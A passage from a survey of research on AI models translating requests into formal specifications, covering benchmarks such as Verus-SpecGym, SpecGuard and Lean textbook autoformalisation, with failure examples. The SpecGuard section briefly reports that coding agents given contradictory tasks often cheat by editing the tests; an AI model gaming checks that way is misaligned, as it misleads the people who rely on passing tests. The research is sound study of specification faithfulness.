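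The three models translate only the answer. They all rely on the same formal version of the policy, so agreement among them can't reveal a mistake in it. For example, an airline's policy says that passengers who don't travel on a flight that operated can't get a refund, but a later section lists exceptions. The automatic translation didn't treat these as exceptions, so one rule refused a refund to a passenger who had been denied boarding and another granted it. The solver reported the contradiction, and a person had to correct the rules.

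People spent several hours revising this policy with the system's help. On 62 test statements, approvals of valid answers rose from 11 to 20 out of 44, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. The test is small, and the revisers had seen some of the statements, but the result suggests that time spent revising the policy can help more than translating the answers again.

### Feedback from the user

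All these methods compare translations of the same words, so they can't supply anything the words leave out. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) lets the user supply what is missing. A model translates a request into signal temporal logic and then describes the formula in English. The user accepts the description or explains what is wrong with it, in which case the model tries again, for up to ten rounds.

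One request was for a projector room's blind to stay closed for the next five minutes. The model first wrote `F[0,300] blind_closed`, which was described as meaning that the blind is closed at some point within the next 300 seconds. The user replied that it had to stay closed throughout, and the model changed `F` to `G`.

Ye and Yin tested this on 500 requirements written by experts, with a language model simulating the user. The four strongest translators were right 81–89% of the time on their first attempt. After feedback, the simulated user accepted 98.0–99.2% of their formulas. Experts audited 634 accepted formulas and confirmed that 629 were correct.

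The content of the feedback mattered more than the extra attempts. Qwen3.8-27B reached 98% when the simulated user gave real corrections, but 88% when the user said only that the formula was wrong and asked for another try. Some models made little use of feedback. The smallest improved from 6.8% to 7.8%. A somewhat larger one formalised only one of the four constraints in a request, then repeated the same formula from the fourth round to the tenth despite corrections each time.

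Real users also took part in 280 sessions and accepted a formula in 72% of them. The acceptance rate ranged from 7.5% with the smallest model to 100% with Qwen3.8-27B. These figures don't show how often the accepted formulas were correct, and people tend to approve specifications too readily. They are more likely to notice a mistake with this method than by reading a raw formula, as long as the description includes the detail that is wrong.

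### When the request is ambiguous

If a request has two reasonable readings, agreement between models shows at most that they chose the same one. Dai and colleagues discuss a task that involves checking whether a first word contains a second word or any rotation of it. The description doesn't specify the answer when the second word is empty. When the model wrote specifications in ordinary logic, 13 of the 22 usable ones required "true" for an empty second word, and two required "false". Voting would have selected "true" without revealing the ambiguity.

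The results were different for the two contrapuntal languages. When the second word is empty, eight of ten specifications in one language required "false", while all ten in the other required "true". Either result alone would have looked like strong agreement, but comparing them reveals a choice for the user to make. The benchmark's designers chose "true", but another user might want "false".

Translations can disagree even when a request is clear, as in the example about the last drop in a list, where most of the disagreement came from mistakes. Whether the cause is ambiguity or a mistake, a case where two translations differ is worth showing to the user. When its models disagree, Amazon's system presents two translations and a situation that fits one but not the other.

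A method that pushes models towards agreement can lose this information. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) has several models write temporal-logic formulas, uses automata (simple abstract machines) to find where the formulas differ in meaning, and guides the models towards a single formula. It reached 96.4% and 100% accuracy on two strictly filtered sets of requirements, but the researchers had first removed 48% of the benchmark data because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. When a requirement is ambiguous, the models may agree on a reading the user didn't intend.

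Some ambiguities won't produce disagreement between models. If asked to remove duplicates from a list of numbers, nearly every model would probably keep one copy of each number. A user who wanted repeated numbers removed entirely would get the wrong specification from all of them, and comparing the specifications wouldn't reveal the ambiguity.

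## How faithfully do current AI systems translate, and where do they fail?

Researchers have measured how often AI systems write faithful specifications for programming exercises, bug reports in real software and mathematical theorems. The scores range from under 25% to over 95%, depending on the model, the kind of task and how the researchers judged correctness.

### Programming exercises

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 581 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming website. For each problem, the agent had to write a contract for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. The agent could run the verifier, read documentation and revise its draft until it had spent $2.50 or 75 minutes.

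The researchers ran each contract on four groups of tests because they had no reference contracts to compare it with. The tests checked whether the precondition accepted valid inputs and rejected invalid ones, and whether the postcondition accepted correct outputs and rejected wrong ones. Each problem had about 230 tests on average, and a contract counted as correct only if it passed them all.

Many of the tests come from "hacks", awkward inputs that Codeforces competitors submit to try to break each other's programs. When a program fails on a valid input, its wrong output is a mutant caused by a real programmer's error, so it resembles the natural mistakes that Lahiri recommends for testing specifications.

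The results, published in May 2026, were:

| Model | Passed every test | Passed every test that calls for acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.3% | 31.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.5% | 24.8% |

Among the GPT-5.3-Codex contracts that accepted everything they should have, about a quarter also accepted something they should have rejected. The last three models often wrote contracts that didn't compile, so their low scores partly reflect difficulty with Verus rather than with the problems themselves.

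GPT-5.3-Codex could often solve problems that it specified incorrectly. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems where the model's contract was wrong and each input had only one right answer. The model wrote a correct Python program for 153 of them. This may be partly because a contract has to state assumptions about the input that a program can rely on without stating.

Some of the mistakes are easy to understand. One problem asks for pairs of numbers with no common factor above 1. GPT-5.3-Codex required only that the numbers not both be even, which allows 3 and 6. Another problem asks for four sticks that form a rectangle with the smallest possible value of $P^2/S$, where $P$ is the perimeter and $S$ the area. In one example, the sticks can form a 1 by 2 rectangle, for which this value is 18, or a 1 by 8 rectangle, for which it is 40.5. The model's contract accepted any rectangle made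 from the available sticks, so a program that returned the 1 by 8 rectangle could pass verification.

In a third problem, the input is $n$ rectangles, at least $n-1$ of which are guaranteed to share a point, and the program must find such a point. Both GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini left out the guarantee, so their contracts require a point even when none exists, and no program can satisfy them. This mistake is less dangerous than the one about sticks because it makes verification fail, but it would leave a programmer looking for a bug in a correct program.

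Results on individual problems also varied between attempts. GPT-5.3-Codex got 56–58% of the problems right in each of three runs through the whole set, but it got 75.6% right at least once and only 34.8% right all three times. Trying again therefore helps if there is a good way to choose among the attempts. The model's own judgment isn't reliable enough for this. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own contracts, it approved 49 of the 191 that compiled but had failed the tests.

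Dai and colleagues cite a lower figure for Python from *Beyond Postconditions* (2025), in which Richter and Wehrheim had the chat version of GPT-5 write ten contracts for each of 164 short exercises. A tool then spent up to a minute looking for an input on which the contract raised a false alarm about a correct program, and found none for 81.1% of the contracts. Of these, 39.5% rejected every faulty program in a test set with a median of 55 faulty programs per exercise. The paper's definition supports this reading of the 39.5%, although one sentence in the paper describes it as a share of all contracts. If the definition is right, about 32% of all contracts passed both tests.

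Rejecting every faulty program is a demanding standard, since a contract that catches 54 out of 55 fails. But GPT-5 also did much worse when Richter and Wehrheim asked only for a postcondition, and the share of contracts without false alarms fell from 81.1% to 13.0%. Much of this drop follows from the scoring, which counts a contract as wrong if it covers inputs the task excludes, but the tool did report bugs in correct programs. One exercise asks for the largest prime factor of a number that is greater than 1 and not prime. The postcondition didn't restrict the input to such numbers, so the tool reported a bug in the correct program for the number 1. It also didn't require the prime factor to be the largest, so it would accept 2 as the answer for 12.

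Liu and colleagues tested their tool Monty on 541 Java assertions about 22 classes that store collections of items. Monty uses a model to generate several candidate assertions, then translates each back into English and compares it with the request, clause by clause. It also runs the candidates on the existing code. It keeps both the best candidate that the code satisfies and the best one that the code violates, because an assertion that correctly describes what the programmer intended may fail if the code has a bug. If both seem plausible, Monty prompts the programmer to decide a case where they differ.

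With Qwen2.5-Coder, a fairly small model, Monty's answers were right 91.6% of the time on one set of assertions and 85% on another, compared with 75% and 64% for the model alone. Larger models gained less. The "programmer" answering the questions was software that already had the right assertion, so a real person might not do as well.

### Bug reports in real software

Programming exercises describe a small task completely, whereas people usually write bug reports for readers who know the software. In *SpecGuard*, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) used 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of bug reports from open-source projects, each with tests for the repair. They altered the tests to contradict the reports. They wanted to detect the contradiction before an AI agent started work, because agents given such a task often cheat, for example by editing the tests.

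SpecGuard uses a language model in three roles. In the first, the model writes a Lean specification from the report and the code, without seeing the tests. In the second, it translates the tests into Lean. In the third, it writes a connector that matches the situation in each test to the specification's inputs. Lean then checks whether the specification and the test require different results. If they do, the check proves that no program can satisfy both.

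With GPT-5.6 Sol in all three roles, SpecGuard proved a conflict in 51.1% of the tasks whose tests had been altered. It wrongly found no conflict in 8.1% and reached no conclusion in 34.9%. In the rest, it found a conflict by running the specification but couldn't prove it. It also reported conflicts in 6.0% of the original tasks.

These figures don't measure faithfulness directly, because a faithful specification can fail to yield a proof for other reasons. A manual audit of 60 successful proofs measured it more directly, and classed 52 of the formalisations as faithful, two as weak and six as spurious. Lean had accepted all 60 proofs, and all 60 verdicts were right because the tests contradicted the reports. The system therefore reached eight of its correct verdicts from formalisations that didn't properly represent the task.

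Across all runs with four models, SpecGuard produced a proof 55.0% of the time when the report covered the tested behaviour and 32.0% when it didn't. The report didn't cover it in 51 of the 349 tasks. Biyani and Dvijotham think the appropriate verdict for those tasks is "inconclusive", which was the result in 56.9% of their runs. The proofs for those tasks are harder to interpret, because the model must have taken the behaviour from the existing code or from its own expectations. A programmer might do the same and be right, but the report isn't evidence for that part of the specification.

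On tasks that needed long algorithms, SpecGuard proved a conflict in 17.8% of runs, gave a wrong verdict in 2.2%, and usually reached no conclusion. It was wrong more often on tests that depend on fixtures, which are data or settings prepared before a test runs, such as a database with three customers. It gave a wrong verdict in 27.4% of these runs, slightly more often than it produced a proof.

The researchers also traced the causes of 99 wrong verdicts. The connector was responsible for 69%, the specification for 20% and the translation of the tests for 8%. None came from Lean's proof checking. Suppose a specification describes a function that returns a date, while the test looks for that date on a web page. Both formal texts may be right, but if the connector assumes that the page puts the day first when it puts the month first, SpecGuard will report a conflict that doesn't exist. A specification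 for real software must therefore correctly describe how its terms correspond to parts of the program, as well as what was requested.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, giving the system both the original and the altered tests raised the proportion of proofs from 51.1% to 67.0%, because the difference between the two sets of tests showed which behaviour was in dispute. Someone checking a project for a malicious change would often have both versions, but not if the tests were wrong from the start.

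SpecGuard did far better on self-contained problems. Biyani and Dvijotham also had it write specifications for 187 competition-style exercises that already had human-written ones, and Lean proved 180 of the new specifications (96.3%) equivalent to the originals. Of 22 real conflicts between tests and intended behaviour that they found on GitHub, SpecGuard detected nine, proved eight of those nine, and reached no conclusion on twelve. So the models can write accurate Lean when the exercise contains everything they need, and much of the difficulty with real software comes from the surrounding code and from what the report leaves out.

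### Mathematical theorems

A theorem in Lean compiles if its grammar is correct and its parts fit together, even if it means something different from the English original. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often this happens with 227 statements from four university textbooks. They accepted a translation if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded its faithfulness at least 9 out of 10. This rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers in 54 of 59 randomly sampled cases.

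The main system tested was an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could search Lean's library and read Lean's error messages. It produced a statement that compiled for 87.2% of the theorems, but one that the two models also accepted for only 57.7% of them. People then reviewed all 67 translations that compiled but that the models rejected, and confirmed that 54 were wrong. So over a quarter of the statements that compiled did not match the theorem.

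Lean's error messages helped GPT-5.2 produce more faithful translations, but they also made compilation a less reliable sign of faithfulness. Without tools, the model produced 54 statements that compiled, of which 45 passed the faithfulness test. With error messages as its only tool, it produced 203 that compiled, of which 127 passed. The number that compiled but failed rose from 9 to 76. A model that keeps changing a statement until it compiles can end up with one that no longer means the same as the original.

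In one example, the theorem is that a function on a certain region has a logarithm exactly when it is never zero and it turns every loop in the region into a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. The agent's version of the second condition requires only that for every loop in the region, there is some loop that can shrink this way. It doesn't require the second loop to come from the first. A loop that never leaves its starting point qualifies, so the condition always holds.

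Another theorem is that if a nonempty set of square matrices is closed under products and inverses, it contains the identity matrix. The textbook assumes that the matrices have inverses. In Lean's library, Mathlib, the inverse operation has to return something for every matrix, like the lookup function in Coq, so it returns the zero matrix when there is no inverse. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore satisfies every assumption in the Lean statement but doesn't contain the identity, so the statement is false. The three human reviewers graded this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10, which suggests that the mistake is easy to miss.

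Newer models do much better. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced statements that compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the theorems. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83.3% of each model's translations, compared with 20.7% of its own attempts without tools. Zhang and colleagues then had two AI models review the 54 translations it rejected, with Lean available for checking. They classed only four as translation errors. They attributed most of the other rejections to mistakes by GPT-5.2 and some to defects in the textbook statements.

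This is strong evidence of improvement, but it doesn't show that the new models are almost always right. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and the textbooks are public, so the models may have been trained on them. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewers, so it was partly judging its own work. On earlier translations that people had labelled, the review missed about one error in six.

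The result also has an awkward consequence for anyone who uses a model to check translations. Let $e$ be the share of translations that are wrong, $f$ the share of faithful ones that the judge rejects and $m$ the share of wrong ones that it accepts. The share of rejections that are real errors is

$$\frac{e(1-m)}{e(1-m)+(1-e)f}$$

Suppose $f$ and $m$ are both 10%. If 30% of the translations are wrong, 79% of the rejections are real errors. If only 1% are wrong, the figure falls to 8%, or about eleven false alarms for each real error. Someone reading all the rejected translations might reasonably stop paying attention.

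All these theorems use concepts that people have already defined in Mathlib. In *Theory-Level Autoformalization*, Min, He and colleagues (2026) point out that many subjects don't have such definitions yet. In one formal system for Euclidean geometry, the best method they know of translates 71.4% of theorem statements, but only after people have written the definitions. As of April 2026, they knew of no method that attempted to write those definitions. A mistake in a definition could do more damage than one in a theorem statement, because it affects every theorem that uses the definition.

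### Proving an easier problem

People also make mistakes when they formalise mathematics, and AI provers then work on the wrong statements. Poiroux and colleagues found many errors in ProofNet. Min and colleagues report that people have found and fixed at least 58 errors in PutnamBench, a collection of 672 formal statements of university competition problems, since its publication in November 2024. If an error makes a problem easier, a prover can get credit without solving the intended problem.

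Erdős problem 124 shows how this can happen with a research question. In November 2025, Aristotle, a Lean-based system made by the company Harmonic, proved a formal version of the problem, and early announcements described it as open for nearly 30 years. The problem starts with several different whole numbers $d_1, \dots, d_r$, each at least 3, such that

$$\frac{1}{d_1-1}+\dots+\frac{1}{d_r-1}\ge 1$$

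It asks whether every sufficiently large number is a sum of powers of these numbers, using each power of each $d_i$ at most once.

The formal version allowed the zeroth power, which is always 1, and this makes the proof short. The proof builds a list of the powers, adding them one at a time in increasing order. If $N$ is the next power to add, the powers of each $d_i$ below $N$ add up to at least $(N-1)/(d_i-1)$. By the condition above, all the powers below $N$ together then add up to at least $N-1$. So if sums of the earlier powers make every number up to their total, adding $N$ leaves no gap, and the same holds at each later step.

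In 1996, Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li published a harder version that leaves out the lowest powers, including 1, and requires that the $d_i$ have no common factor. Without 1, the argument above fails at the first step. The requirement about common factors is needed because if all the $d_i$ were even, every sum would be even. Aristotle's proof didn't settle this version. But Erdős also stated the problem elsewhere without that requirement, and it is unclear whether he meant to allow the zeroth power, so the mismatch wasn't simply a translation error. The proof settles one reasonable reading of what he wrote, though probably not the question that mathematicians found difficult.

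Textbooks have similar problems. Zhang and colleagues flagged 18 of their 227 statements because they were false as written or had lost necessary context when extracted from the book. A translator can reproduce such a statement literally or repair it, and a judge may mark either choice as a mistake.

### Kinds of failure

The table gives a real example of each of six common failures, including some from earlier sections.

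| Failure | What the request says | What goes wrong | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost condition | Choose four sticks that form the rectangle with the smallest $P^2/S$ | The contract accepts any rectangle made from the sticks | Agarwal and colleagues |
| Changed domain | A claim about groups | The theorem makes the claim about monoids, for which it is false | Mohammad and Sheikh |
| Wrong quantifier | Keep the blind closed for the next five minutes | The formula requires it to be closed at some moment in that time | Ye and Yin |
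| Vacuous claim | The function turns every loop into one that can shrink to a point | The condition requires only that some such loop exists | Zhang and colleagues |
| Wrong library definition | A set of matrices is closed under inverses | The library gives matrices without an inverse the "inverse" zero | Zhang and colleagues |
| Unstated requirement | Check whether a word contains any rotation of a second word | The description doesn't cover an empty second word, so the model has to guess | Dai and colleagues |

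Better models should reduce the first five kinds of failure. In each case, the request and ordinary knowledge of the subject give the translator what it needs, and the improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra suggests that models are getting better at using this information. Many errors by the weaker systems in Zhang and colleagues' study were crude, such as replacing a theorem with the word `True`. Errors involving library definitions may persist longer. In one of the four errors found in the newer models' work, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to count the different groups of a given size, but Lean used the library's standard multiplication for all of them. The resulting statement is false for groups of size four.

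When a request leaves out a requirement, even a better model has to either guess what the person would want or ask. A model with more knowledge of people and software will guess right more often, but any guess adds a decision to the specification that the person never made, and nothing in the text marks it as a guess. Asking takes people's time. If SpecGuard with GPT-5.6 Sol holds back only the tasks where it finds a conflict, it catches 57.0% of the altered tasks and delays 6.0% of the original ones. If it also sends every inconclusive case to a person, it catches about 92% of the altered tasks but delays roughly 24% of the original ones.
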